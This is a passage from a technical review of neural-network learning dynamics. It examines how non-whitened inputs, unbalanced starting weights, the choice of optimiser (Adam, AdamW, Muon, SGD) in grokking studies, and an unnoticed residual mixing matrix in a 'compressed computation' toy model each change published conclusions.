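where 1 + ρ is the variance along μ and A is the component of β along μ. In the example, ρ = 20, A = 0.3 and ν is about 3. The coupling is zero if the variances are equal (ρ = 0) or if β lies along a principal axis (A = 0 or A = 1). The second phase thus requires unequal variances and misalignment together. A study that made the variances unequal but kept the target on a principal axis would find no change in the number of phases.

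### A second source of stages

Only the initial plateau in this pattern requires the second layer. A single-layer network trained on the same data learns the coefficient along μ 21 times as fast as the perpendicular one, so its error would quickly fall from 2.8 to about 0.91 and then decline slowly.

A researcher who removes whitening and still sees a fast phase followed by a slow one might conclude that the mechanism of Saxe and colleagues still operates, when the unequal input variances alone would have produced both phases. Training a single-layer network on the same data would reveal the mistake. It would be better to test whether the two-layer network has a plateau that the single-layer one lacks, or whether each mode rises along an S-shaped curve.

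The learning rate also needs retuning for each kind of input. Directions with high variance make the loss surface steeper, so a learning rate that works on whitened inputs may make training unstable when one direction has 21 times the variance. Measuring time in units of τ keeps the comparison fair when the learning rates differ.

### How misaligned real data are

Gidel and colleagues checked three image datasets for both assumptions, using scores on which 0 means that the assumption holds exactly.

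| Dataset | Departure from shared axes | Departure from whitened inputs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.028 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 0.17 | 0.70 |

They describe the first score as two orders of magnitude smaller than the second, but it is about 25 times smaller for MNIST, 23 times for CIFAR-10 and only 4 times for ImageNet. Still, shared axes are clearly the more realistic assumption by this measure.

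Misalignment can be harmful even when the score is low. The score divides the off-diagonal part of the covariance by the size of the whole matrix, so one direction with a very large variance can make the rest look small. The data of Watanabe and colleagues would score about 0.19, close to ImageNet's score, but the network's first direction on that data is 64 degrees away from the correct one. For a task with one output, the angle between Σβ and β is a more direct check.

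The theory also gives little reason to expect the stages to appear when the data are slightly misaligned. Gidel and colleagues showed that ignoring a misalignment of size ε causes an error of at most ε·e^(ct²), where c is a constant and t is training time. This bound grows so quickly that it barely constrains modes that emerge late. Their proof of sudden jumps also requires the misalignment to shrink along with the starting weights. For a starting value of 0.001, the rate they assume would make ε about 10⁻⁴⁰. This is far smaller than the misalignment in any real dataset, so only experiments can show whether the stages still appear when ε is 0.03 or 0.17.

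### Silent alignment

Whitening is essential to another result on these networks, which concerns the neural tangent kernel. This kernel measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, found that with whitened inputs and small starting weights, the kernel takes its final shape before the loss noticeably falls, and then only grows in size. They called this silent alignment. As a result, the trained network computes nearly the same function as kernel regression with the network's final kernel. Kernel regression predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples.

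In a two-layer linear network with one output of strength s, the alignment takes about 1/s. The loss starts to fall at about (1/s) ln(s/σ²), where σ sets the size of the starting weights, so small starting weights put more time between the two events. The effect also appeared in nonlinear networks. In a ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones, the kernel had aligned with the labels by about time 50, and the loss began to change at about time 300.

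Without whitening, the first layer aligns with Σβ and then turns towards β while the loss is falling. The kernel changes shape while the network fits the data, so silent alignment fails. A linear network still ends up computing the function given by kernel regression with its final kernel, so a test that compared only the final functions would have missed this failure.

Atanasov and colleagues also removed whitening gradually. They raised each singular value of the data matrix to a power γ between 0 and 1, where γ near 0 gives nearly whitened inputs, and trained two-layer ReLU networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The closer the inputs were to whitened, the better the final kernel reproduced the network's function. With less whitening, the loss fell on several timescales instead of along one S-shaped curve, and the kernel kept changing as the loss fell. Even so, the final kernel reproduced the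 network's function much better than the initial kernel did.

Varying γ gradually is more informative than removing whitening in a single step because it shows how quickly the result degrades. But changing γ alters both the spread of the variances and the angle between Σβ and β, so the experiment cannot show which of them degrades the result. Labels that depended on only one principal component would keep Σβ and β aligned at every γ. The researchers also trained these networks with the Adam optimiser, while their theory assumes plain gradient descent.

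### The plateau depends on the starting weights

The mode equation assumes that the two layers start balanced. To see how much this matters, keep the inputs whitened and let δ = w₂² − w₁², which stays constant. The equation becomes

τ da/dt = √(δ² + 4a²) (s − a).

At δ = 0, this is the original equation. At δ = 2, with a₀ still 0.001, the mode with s = 3 is half learned at about 0.27τ and the mode with s = 1 at about 0.33τ. The plateau disappears and the learning stages nearly merge, even though the inputs are whitened and the product of the weights starts at the same small value.

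Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, analysed this in a linear network with a single hidden neuron. They assumed whitened inputs to solve for the exact time course, but their equation for the network's overall coefficients p holds for any Σ. For a balanced start with equal learning rates in both layers, it is

τ dp/dt = |p|(I + p̂p̂ᵀ) Σ(β − p),

where p̂ is p rescaled to length one. The factor |p| slows learning down whenever the coefficients are close to zero. The initial plateau therefore survives the removal of whitening, and Σ only affects how long it lasts and which direction the network takes when it ends. If the readout weight starts much larger than the others, the factor in front of Σ is nearly constant, and the network learns like a single-layer one.

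They also studied implicit bias, meaning which solution training selects when many would fit the data perfectly. Their theorem covers this single-neuron network with any set of inputs, whitened or not, as long as training reaches a perfect fit and p never passes through zero. With very small starting weights, a balanced network and one with a much larger readout weight both favour the solution with the smallest coefficients. A network with a much smaller readout weight instead tends to keep its initial direction.

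The selected solution's test error does depend on the covariance. Watanabe and colleagues derived this error for very large two-layer networks with more input directions than examples. With three times as many directions as examples, whitened inputs give an error of 67% of the target's variance. With ρ = 20 and A = 0.3, as in their main example, the error falls to 22%, but it stays at 67% if the target is perpendicular to μ.

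Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) took the opposite approach in *From Lazy to Rich*, keeping whitened inputs and relaxing the assumption that layers are balanced. They required W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ to be a multiple of the identity matrix, where earlier exact solutions for networks with several outputs had required it to be zero. Their solution covers the whole range from networks whose hidden representations barely change to networks that learn in stages. It tests the assumption about starting weights thoroughly, but it does not show whether any of these results would hold for other inputs.

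The effect of imbalance also depends on the activation function. *Get rich quick* found that in linear networks, only balanced starting weights lead to rapid changes in the hidden representation. In nonlinear networks, starting weights that make the earlier layers learn faster can speed up these changes, and they shortened the time to grokking on modular arithmetic. A conclusion about starting weights drawn from linear networks may therefore be wrong for a ReLU network.

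### Stages without an exact solution

Other researchers have tried to explain the stages without solving for the full time course. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, conjectured that a deep linear network with very small starting weights passes close to a series of saddle points. At a saddle point the gradient is zero, so training slows down nearby, but the loss can still fall in some direction. Each saddle corresponds to a matrix of higher rank than the one before, so the network has learned more components. They proved a theorem only for the path between the first two saddles. Golikov describes a similar conjecture by Li and colleagues, who proved it for the strongest component but not for later ones.

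Results about the first stage are easier to prove because the weights are still tiny. The terms containing Σ are cubic in the weights, while those containing C are linear, so C alone determines what grows first, whether or not the inputs are whitened. The next stage depends on the remaining correlation, C − W₂W₁Σ. Whitened or aligned inputs leave the modes not yet learned unchanged in this matrix. But if the inputs are misaligned, its strongest component can point in a new direction, and the network may no longer learn modes in the order given by the singular values of C.

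Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, extended the idea to nonlinear two-layer networks. They approximate training by alternating between two steps. In the first, inactive neurons slowly turn towards a useful direction, which produces a plateau in the loss. In the second, one of them grows rapidly, which produces a drop. They proved that this approximation becomes exact for very small starting weights in diagonal linear networks, where each input has its own weights. The approximation also predicts that networks with squared activations trained on modular addition learn the sines and cosines in decreasing order of coefficient size.

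*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) replaces whitening with weaker conditions on how the covariance interacts with the directions that determine the target. One condition is that the average of the inputs associated with a target direction v lies along Σv, the same kind of rotated direction that Watanabe and colleagues' network learned first. The theory mainly predicts when a network leaves its first plateau. The paper separately uses targets made of several features to study whether those features then emerge one at a time or all together.

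## Changing the optimiser

The theory that predicts stages in deep linear networks assumes plain gradient descent, which developers rarely use for large language models. Adam has long been the default optimiser, and developers have since used Muon, which appeared in 2024, to train the hidden layers of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as Xin notes in *Tune the Baseline First* (2026). Gradient descent is therefore an idealisation with at least two plausible alternatives.

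### What each optimiser does to the gradient

The gradient for a weight matrix is a matrix G of the same shape, whose entries give the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. Gradient descent multiplies G by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights. Adam first divides each entry by a running estimate of that entry's usual size, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. Muon orthogonalises G, which means setting every non-zero singular value to 1 while keeping the singular vectors. It does this approximately, using a few rounds of matrix multiplication called Newton–Schulz iterations. Adam and Muon also average over recent gradients, a technique called momentum.

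Suppose G has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), so its singular values are 3 and 1. The table shows each optimiser's first step, without the learning rate and the minus sign.

| Optimiser | Rows of the step | Size along the strong component | Size along the weak component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| Adam | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Muon | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

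Adam's step here contains none of the weak component. If G were diagonal, with entries 3 and 1, Adam and Muon would take the same step. Muon equalises the components in any orientation, but Adam does so only when they line up with individual weights.

### Coupled and decoupled weight decay

Weight decay can enter the update in two places. Coupled decay adds λw to the gradient for a weight w before the optimiser processes that gradient. Decoupled decay lets the optimiser process the gradient alone, then subtracts λw times the learning rate from the weight. The two are identical for plain gradient descent. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017), Loshchilov and Hutter showed that they differ for Adam, and proposed the decoupled version now called AdamW. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) adds that momentum alone is enough to make them differ.

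With coupled decay, Adam divides each weight's decay term by the usual size of that weight's gradient. If two weights have the same value but one has gradients 100 times as large, coupled decay shrinks that one about 1/100 as much, while decoupled decay shrinks both equally.

The same decay value can therefore have very different effects under Adam and AdamW. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026), networks trained on modular addition grokked under Adam with a coupled decay of 0.001. Of the four values tried with AdamW (0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1), only 1 led to grokking within 20,000 epochs. A researcher who switched to AdamW but kept the decay at 0.001 might have concluded that grokking depends on coupled decay.

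### Retuning the learning rate and the decay together

At every step, decoupled decay shrinks each weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times λ, so changing the learning rate also changes the decay. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) tuned both settings for AdamW, Muon and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on modular addition, with three seeds each. SGD needed learning rates 10 to 100 times as high, and therefore much smaller values of λ. With λ at 0.001 or 0.0025, it grokked in every run at all the learning rates tried. At 0.005, it grokked only at the two lower learning rates. Its best setting reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs after a median of 800 steps, within the range of the other two optimisers. With AdamW's λ, SGD would probably have failed, and grokking would have seemed to need an adaptive optimiser.

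Xin measured how much of a reported advantage can come from poor tuning by comparing Muon with constant decay to a variant that weakens the decay as the learning rate falls. At shared settings, the variant improved the loss of a small language model by 0.035 bits per byte. Tuning each version separately reduced this improvement by over 90%, to 0.0026, though some improvement remained in all four pairs of seeds. In a simpler analysis that tuned only the decay, the share of the improvement that remained grew from 10% to 21% as the model became eight times larger, although the larger models had one seed each.

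Even in a well-tuned comparison, changing the optimiser may change only the speed of learning, so that the network goes through the same stages and reaches the same solution. A claim about mechanism then still holds, although a target result that must appear within a set number of steps may not. If the optimiser changes the order in which the network learns things or the solution it reaches, the claim about mechanism may be wrong for the new optimiser.

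### Muon in the linear network

In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) studied the order of learning. They analysed a simplified Muon that orthogonalises exactly and has no momentum, on the two-layer linear network with whitened inputs and tiny starting weights aligned with the modes. They credit the main result to earlier work by Vasudeva and colleagues.

Take again a mode of strength s with weights w₁ and w₂ and product a = w₁w₂. Its singular value is w₂(s − a) in the first layer's gradient and w₁(s − a) in the second's. Gradient descent changes the weights at these rates, which gives the S-shaped curves described earlier. Simplified Muon replaces both values with 1 for as long as a is below s. Both weights then grow at a constant rate from almost zero, so

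w₁ = w₂ = t, and a(t) = min(t², s).

Every mode follows the same curve until it is complete, which for a mode of strength s happens at t = √s. With strengths of 3 and 1, the weaker mode is complete at t = 1, when the stronger one is only a third complete, and the stronger one finishes at t = 1.73. This reverses the order under gradient descent, which learned the stronger mode first. The result that the network finishes its strongest mode first therefore depends on gradient descent.

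The long plateau also disappears. Reducing the starting value of a from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ doubles the time gradient descent takes to half learn the mode with s = 1, but hardly affects simplified Muon, because the size of its steps does not depend on the size of the weights.

The aligned start is a stronger assumption for Muon than for gradient descent. Under gradient descent, small random weights align with the modes early in training because the strongest direction grows fastest. Dragutinović and colleagues point out, in their discussion of attention, that this alignment doesn't happen if all directions grow equally. Still, their simulations of the linear network from small random weights closely followed the formula. The main departure was that modes kept oscillating after the network had learned them, because orthogonalisation turns a tiny remaining error into a full-sized step.

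*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in a different model, a single weight matrix that stores facts and predicts answers through a softmax, the function language models use to turn scores into probabilities. Under gradient descent, the loss on a fact that occurs with frequency p falls as 1/(pt) at late times t, so a fact 100 times rarer has 100 times the loss. Under simplified Muon, the loss on every fact falls exponentially at nearly the same rate. The model has no second layer, so it has no plateaus from multiplying small weights. Muon's equalising effect therefore does not depend on those plateaus. The analysis assumes that the vectors representing different facts are orthogonal.

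### Tests beyond the linear model

Dragutinović and colleagues then trained a convolutional network with the full Muon algorithm on handwritten digits. Each training image also had one bright pixel whose position gave the answer, so the network could use the digit, the pixel or both. They tuned the learning rate for each optimiser and tested the networks on images where the digit and pixel disagreed. SGD networks relied on the digit for longer and still favoured it at the end, whereas Muon networks started using the pixel earlier and ended up favouring it. SGD also did better on images without the pixel, but Muon did better on them when the training pixel was brighter, so which optimiser was preferable depended on the data.

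Another experiment tested whether networks find structure that several tasks share. A linear network had seven input encoders and seven output decoders joined by one hidden layer. The target function was the same for every pairing of encoder and decoder, but the network was trained on only 14 of the 49 pairings. It fitted those 14 and also gave the right answers for the other 35 when trained with SGD, but failed on the other 35 when trained with simplified Muon. Under gradient descent, a pathway that serves many pairings receives a larger gradient and so grows faster than one that serves a single pairing, an advantage that Muon's orthogonalisation removes.

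The last test used a small transformer that continued sequences such as 1, 3, 5, 7, 1, which count around a cycle of eight numbers in fixed skips. Training included skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. With SGD, the network also learned to continue sequences with a skip of −2, but with Muon it did not.

| Change to the setup | SGD continues the unseen skip | Muon continues the unseen skip |
|---|---|---|
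| None | Yes | No |
| Skip of −1 left out of training instead of −2 | Yes | No |
| Three or four attention heads per layer instead of two | Yes | No |
| Cross-entropy instead of squared error | No | No |
| Layer normalisation added | No | No |
| MLP layers added | No | No |

The difference between the optimisers therefore also depends on idealisations. Language models normally use cross-entropy, normalisation and MLP layers, and adding any one of these removed SGD's advantage. Poor tuning may explain part of this, since SGD's loss eventually exploded with cross-entropy. Until someone retunes these variants, the transformer experiment is weak evidence about language models. The result for the linear network doesn't depend on that experiment.

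### Which part of Muon speeds up grokking

Early explanations of grokking disagreed about the optimiser's role. In 2022, Thilak and colleagues connected grokking with instabilities that adaptive optimisers such as Adam produce late in training. Other researchers emphasised weight decay. In their account, summarised in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026), a network that starts with large weights fits its training data quickly, and decay then slowly shrinks the weights until the network generalises. In one theory, the delay is about log(α)/λ, where α is the scale of the starting weights and λ is the strength of the weight decay. However, networks sometimes generalise without weight decay. *Exploring Grokking* (2024) notes that some did so in the original experiments when they trained on a large share of the data.

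Adam's instabilities are not necessary for grokking either, since networks trained with tuned SGD also grok. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained 20 networks with orthogonalised updates in the hidden layer, normalised gradient steps in the output layer, weight decay and no momentum. In all 20, accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to over 90% while the network classified every training pair correctly.

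In 2025, Tveit and colleagues reported that networks grok faster when trained with Muon than with AdamW. To find out why, Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, separated Muon's orthogonalisation from its scale factor, which depends on the shape of the matrix. Wang trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, using 40% of the pairs, and recorded when accuracy on the other pairs first reached 95% and when it reached 95% and stayed there. The table gives averages over five seeds, with standard deviations for the first crossing.

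| Update to the hidden matrices | First crossing (steps) | Lasting success (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised and scaled (Muon) | 1,856 ± 118 | 1,856 |
| Orthogonalised only | 1,744 ± 113 | 1,744 |
| Scaled only | 3,088 ± 1,107 | 4,932 |
| AdamW | 2,372 ± 360 | 4,488 |

Orthogonalisation alone beat AdamW by 26% in one of two preregistered comparisons (p = 0.010), and adding the scale factor made no significant difference. The experiment cannot show whether the two parts interact, because it tested AdamW instead of the same optimiser with both parts removed. The scale factor is a minor change, since it equals 1 unless a matrix has more outputs than inputs.

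The advantage in first crossings depends on the learning rate. In a sweep of three rates with four seeds each, the best average was 838 steps for AdamW, 881 for Muon and 731 for orthogonalisation alone. At their best rates, Muon was therefore no faster than AdamW, while orthogonalisation alone took 13% fewer steps than AdamW. Muon kept an advantage in lasting success, with a best average of 4,744 steps compared with 6,044 for AdamW. But Muon's 4,744 steps came at the learning rate of the main experiment, where it had taken only 1,856. The sweep includes times above 7,000 steps, so longer runs may have exposed relapses that the main experiment ended too early to record.

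The other preregistered comparison reduced the number of Newton–Schulz iterations from five to one, which makes the orthogonalisation less exact. Over eight seeds and without the scale factor, the first crossing came at 1,395 steps, compared with 1,750 for standard Muon (p = 0.005). But six of the eight networks later collapsed, and lasting success came at 3,800 steps instead of 1,750, so the ranking depends on which measure the researcher chose beforehand.

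On subtraction, standard Muon averaged 8,925 steps, orthogonalisation alone 6,230 and AdamW 5,850. The scale factor, which hardly mattered for addition, was harmful here. Orthogonalisation alone did not beat AdamW, although Wang writes that it did.

How settings are selected can also inflate the difference in speed. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi, 2026) reports that AdamW took a median of 8,300 steps to grok and Muon 5,400, a ratio of 1.54. The researchers picked the fastest AdamW setting that didn't relapse, but every Muon setting relapsed, so they picked the fastest Muon setting overall. When the fastest AdamW setting overall is used too, the ratio is only 1.17.

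Janati and colleagues traced five of those relapses to the output layer, which was trained with AdamW rather than Muon. When the training loss is almost zero, rounding errors in the usual calculation of cross-entropy distort the gradient. After they corrected the calculation, none of the five networks collapsed on both training and test data within 100,000 steps. When they instead cut Muon's learning rate tenfold, all five still collapsed. However, four networks with an added normalisation step collapsed even with accurate gradients.

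### Whether the optimiser changes the solution

Wang also found signs that the optimisers lead to different solutions. When the networks grokked, the largest singular value of their weights averaged 5.5 with Muon and 15.9 with AdamW. The embedding, the matrix that turns each number into a vector, used a few frequencies heavily with AdamW but nearly all frequencies equally with Muon.

An embedding that had kept its random starting pattern would also use all frequencies about equally. To rule this out, Wang measured the distance between the starting and final embeddings, which was about 99% of the starting embedding's length for both optimisers. But weight decay could produce the same distance by shrinking the embedding almost to zero without changing its pattern. Comparing the directions of the starting and final embeddings would show whether the pattern changed, and deleting frequencies would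 show which ones the network uses.

Deletion tests need care too. Janati and colleagues prove that keeping all the frequencies of a + b amounts to averaging over every pair with the same sum. This averaging makes even a lookup table that contains only the training pairs perfectly accurate, as long as each sum occurs in training. A convincing test must therefore keep only the few frequencies that the network supposedly uses.

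Sager and colleagues made a more thorough comparison of Adam with eight other optimisers, training MLPs on addition modulo 31 with three seeds for each optimiser. In every case, the scores for the candidate answers showed the same sums of cosines that Nanda and colleagues had found. Removing important frequencies from the Adam networks reduced accuracy much more than removing random ones. The cosines explained only about half of the variance in the scores, but for the Adam networks they were enough to classify every unseen pair correctly.

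The optimisers differed in how many neurons carried out the computation. Sager and colleagues measured this with the participation ratio,

PR = (Σaⱼ)² / (nΣaⱼ²),

where aⱼ is the length of neuron j's outgoing weights and n is the number of neurons. It is 1 if all the lengths are equal and 1/n if only one neuron has any outgoing weight. With Adam it was about 0.6, and 84 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer were almost unused. Giving every neuron in that layer a gradient of the same length raised it to 0.99.

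This change also altered the balance between gradient and coupled decay, so they varied the two separately, with five seeds per condition.

| Gradient of each neuron | Decay of each neuron | Ratio of gradient to decay | Participation ratio | Almost unused neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Original | 0.61 | 84 |
| Equalised | Original | Changed | 0.99 | 0 |
| Original | Rescaled to match | Changed | 0.99 | 0 |
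| Equalised | Rescaled by the same factor | Original | 0.57 | 92 |

When a neuron's gradient is small compared with its decay term, Adam still takes a full-sized step, which mostly shrinks the neuron's weights. AdamW, which applies decay separately from the gradient-based step, gave a participation ratio of 0.91 without any equalisation.

The same explanation fits all nine optimisers. Adam and seven others used coupled decay and had ratios between 0.47 and 0.61. Nero, which normalises each neuron's gradient separately, was the exception at 0.99. Sager and colleagues attribute Nero's ratio to this normalisation, but Nero also ran without weight decay, which alone could explain the result. An optimiser that normalised each neuron's gradient together with the coupled decay had a ratio of 0.59.

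Muon took about five times as long as Adam to grok in these experiments, the opposite of Wang's result on addition. Muon ran at Adam's learning rate and with coupled weight decay, so this is weak evidence of how it performs when properly tuned.

The number of neurons in use also depends on the measure. Sager and colleagues removed the least useful neurons one by one until accuracy fell below 95%. About 70 remained with Adam and 77 with AdamW, even though their participation ratios were very different. After gradient equalisation, 155 remained. There is good evidence that coupled decay makes the outgoing weights more unequal, but not that it greatly reduces the number of neurons the network needs.

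They also changed the training rule after networks had grokked. Equalising the gradients raised the participation ratio from 0.60 to above 0.95 within 300 epochs, while test accuracy stayed above 98%. Going back to ordinary Adam lowered the ratio from 0.99 to 0.72 over 30,000 epochs, and it was still falling. The spread of the weights therefore depends on the current training rule as well as the network's earlier training. Switching a grokked network from AdamW to Muon would apply the same test to Wang's embeddings. If the frequencies evened out while accuracy stayed high, the difference would come from the updates and not from an embedding that had never learned a pattern.

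## Tracing a result to an unlisted assumption: compressed computation

In the earlier cases, a researcher could find the assumptions in a description of the network. Here, two ordinary design choices combined to change the task itself, and the result depended on that change. The claim under test was that a small network performs computation in superposition, meaning that it computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. This is a stronger claim than saying that a network stores many features. Shi and colleagues note that, for some families of sparse true-or-false tasks, a network of fixed depth needs more width to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them.

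### A hundred functions from fifty neurons

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) develops a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms. One of its test networks is meant to compute more functions than it has neurons. The network has 100 input features, each active with probability 0.01, and an active feature's value is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The target output for feature i is xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ).

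A fixed random matrix W_E, with one unit-length row for each feature, turns the input into 1,000 numbers, W_Eᵀx. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons takes these numbers as input, and a residual connection adds them to the layer's output. Multiplying by W_E then gives the 100 outputs. Since the residual connection already passes the input through, the neurons seem to need to compute only the ReLU terms.

Without sharing neurons, the network could compute 50 of the ReLU functions perfectly and ignore the other 50. An active feature is positive half the time, and the square of a positive value averages 1/3, so ignoring a feature costs 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 whenever it is active. Half the features have this error and half have none, which gives an average of 1/12, or 0.0833. (These losses are divided by p, so they don't depend on how often features are active.)

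The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all the features nearly alike. For example, when only feature 42 was active, with a value of 1, output 42 was about 1.6, where the target was 2. The network's 50 neurons seemed to be computing 100 functions. But Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than a solution using superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation" instead.

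### The mixing matrix

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, separated what the neurons contribute from what the residual connection contributes. The residual connection adds W_E W_Eᵀx to the output. This would equal x if the rows of W_E were orthogonal, but random rows are only nearly orthogonal. To reach the target, the neurons therefore have to supply

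ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − W_E W_Eᵀ.

The diagonal of M is zero because the rows have length one, and the other entries are typically about 1/√1000, or 0.03, in size. Training the original network is therefore equivalent to training a plain layer of 50 neurons on labels that each contain a small amount of every other input. The unlisted assumption was that the residual connection passes the input through unchanged.

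The 0.0833 baseline assumes clean labels (M = 0), so the original comparison was between the loss on one task and the baseline for another. Bhagat and colleagues point this out but do not calculate a baseline for the mixed labels.

It may seem odd that contaminated labels can lower the loss. A case with two features and one neuron shows how this can happen. Let the labels be ReLU(x₁) + mx₂ and ReLU(x₂) + mx₁, with only one feature active at a time. The neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and both outputs are w times the result. If the active feature has a positive value v, the errors are (1 − w)v and (m − w)v. The best choice is w = (1 + m)/2, which leaves a squared error of (1 − m)²v²/2. If the feature is −v, the neuron outputs zero and misses the mixing term, at a cost of m²v². The average loss is

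[(1 − m)²/2 + m²]/6.

At m = 0 this is 0.0833, the same as for ignoring one feature. It is lower at m = 1/3, at 0.056, and is back at 0.0833 by m = 2/3. Moderate mixing makes the two labels more alike, so a single neuron can fit both better.

### Five tests

Bhagat and colleagues trained the simplified network with several versions of M.

| Test | Result | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
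| M set to zero | No better than 0.0833 on sparse inputs | The advantage comes from computing 100 ReLU functions |
| M replaced by a random matrix | Loss again below 0.0833 on sparse inputs | The advantage needs the structure of this embedding |
| M replaced by a random symmetric matrix | Almost exactly the original losses | The same |
| Typical size of M's entries varied from 0 to 0.08 | Loss falls up to about 0.03, then rises | The mixing is incidental |
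| Network trained with mixing, then moved to clean labels | Loss returns to the naive level at once | The mixing only helps training find a good solution |

The last test was needed because the first could not rule out a training problem. Braun and colleagues had guessed that the residual connection made training easier but was not the source of the low loss. If so, a network trained on clean labels from the start might fail only because training could not find the good weights. Weights found with the help of mixing should then still work after the mixing is removed, but in the last test they did not.

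The two-feature example behaves the same way. The best weight for m = 1/3 is w = 2/3, but on clean labels this weight gives a loss of 0.093, which is worse than ignoring one of the features. Retraining would change w to 1/2 and lower the loss to 0.0833.

A short calculation shows that, without biases, no choice of weights can beat the naive network on inputs with one active feature. Let W_in and W_out be the weights into and out of the neurons. A lone positive feature of value v produces outputs equal to v times a column of the matrix B = W_out ReLU(W_in), so perfect outputs would require B to be the 100 × 100 identity matrix. But B has rank at most 50, and the squared distance between the identity and any such matrix is at least 50. The average squared error on a lone positive feature is therefore at least v²/2, which makes the loss at least 1/12.

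Bhagat and colleagues found that networks trained with exactly one active feature per input behaved much like those trained with p at or below 0.01, so the calculation applies closely to the original setting. Done beforehand, it would have shown that the ReLU functions alone could not produce a loss of 0.06.

### How the original checks missed it

Braun and colleagues had checked whether the noise in the outputs came from the residual connection, W_E W_Eᵀ, or from the neurons, and found that most of it came from the neurons. Because this check compared only the sizes of the two contributions, it could not show that the neurons' "noise" was partly a correction for the residual connection. Bhagat and colleagues later found that the entries of W_out W_in were strongly correlated with those of M, as one would expect if the neurons were fitting the mixing terms.

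The width of 1,000 dimensions also mattered. Braun and colleagues chose it because the trained network beat the naive baseline there, and at this width the entries of M happen to be close to the size that lowers the loss most. Choosing a setup because it shows an effect is reasonable when the aim is to test another method on it, but it also makes it more likely that the setup contains an artefact that produces the effect.

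The solution that training finds also depends on sparsity, which explains their suspicion about it. With p below about 0.05, training finds the solution that depends on mixing. Above about 0.2, it finds one in which half the features get a neuron each and the network imitates a constant offset for the rest. Both beat 0.0833 at the sparsity they were trained for. Braun and colleagues had evaluated each network only at its own training sparsity, which hid the switch. Testing every network at every sparsity revealed it.

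There is strong evidence that mixing causes the advantage. How the neurons exploit it is only partly understood, and the evidence is weaker. The neurons mostly read and write along the 50 directions in which M has positive eigenvalues. In the two-feature example, the only such direction is the sum x₁ + x₂, which is exactly what the shared neuron reads. Bhagat and colleagues built weights directly from a factorisation of M, without training. These beat 0.0833 for some sizes of M but did not match the trained network.

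### Changing the exponent of the loss

Removing the residual connection makes M zero, but this alone does not produce computation in superposition. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained the network without the connection at p = 0.02 and varied the exponent of the loss. The network learned only half of the 100 functions under squared error, but learned all of them about equally well under every higher exponent they tried (2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8).

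They measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the features' errors divided by their mean. The coefficient is exactly 1 if half the errors are zero and the other half are equal. Squared error gave 0.999, and the higher exponents gave values between 0.028 and 0.046. The values hardly varied between seeds.

The two-feature example, now with m = 0, shows why 2 is the dividing line. For an exponent q and a lone positive feature of value v, sharing the neuron with w = 1/2 gives a loss of 2(v/2)^q, while ignoring one of the features gives an average loss of v^q/2. These are equal at q = 2, so sharing does not reduce squared error when features are active one at a time, though the tie does not explain why training settles on the naive solution. At q = 4, sharing gives a quarter of the loss from ignoring a feature, and a larger network can gain more by spreading its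 error over many outputs. A hundred errors of 0.1 give the same loss as a single error of 1 under squared error, but only a hundredth as much under the fourth power.

### The learned code

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then examined the network trained with the fourth power. The weights from features to neurons cluster around two values, 0.34 and −0.02. Each feature has large weights to only five to seven of the 50 neurons, which act as its codeword. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. When a positive feature is active, its codeword neurons switch on and the ReLU sets most of the others to zero.

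The output weights are nearly a scaled copy of the input weights' pseudoinverse, the matrix that comes closest to undoing them (cosine similarity 0.996). To confirm that the codeword identifies the feature, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activity that one feature produced to the codeword neurons of another. For every pair with codewords of equal length, the second feature's output was then the largest.

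They also rebuilt the network from its codewords and three numbers: one value for all the large input weights, one for all the small ones, and a scale for the pseudoinverse. This version's fourth-power loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network. The naive network's loss was about 28 times as high.

"Three numbers" leaves out the codewords, which involve 5,000 choices about whether a given feature uses a given neuron. The researchers substituted codewords they had designed themselves to see whether those choices mattered.

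| Codewords | Output weights | Fourth-power loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Random, five neurons each | Pseudoinverse | 1.90 |
| Random, rearranged to reduce overlaps | Pseudoinverse | 1.36 |
| Equal use of every neuron, rearranged to reduce overlaps | Pseudoinverse | 1.12 |
| Taken from the trained network | Pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
| Taken from the trained network | Trained for these codewords | 1.06 |

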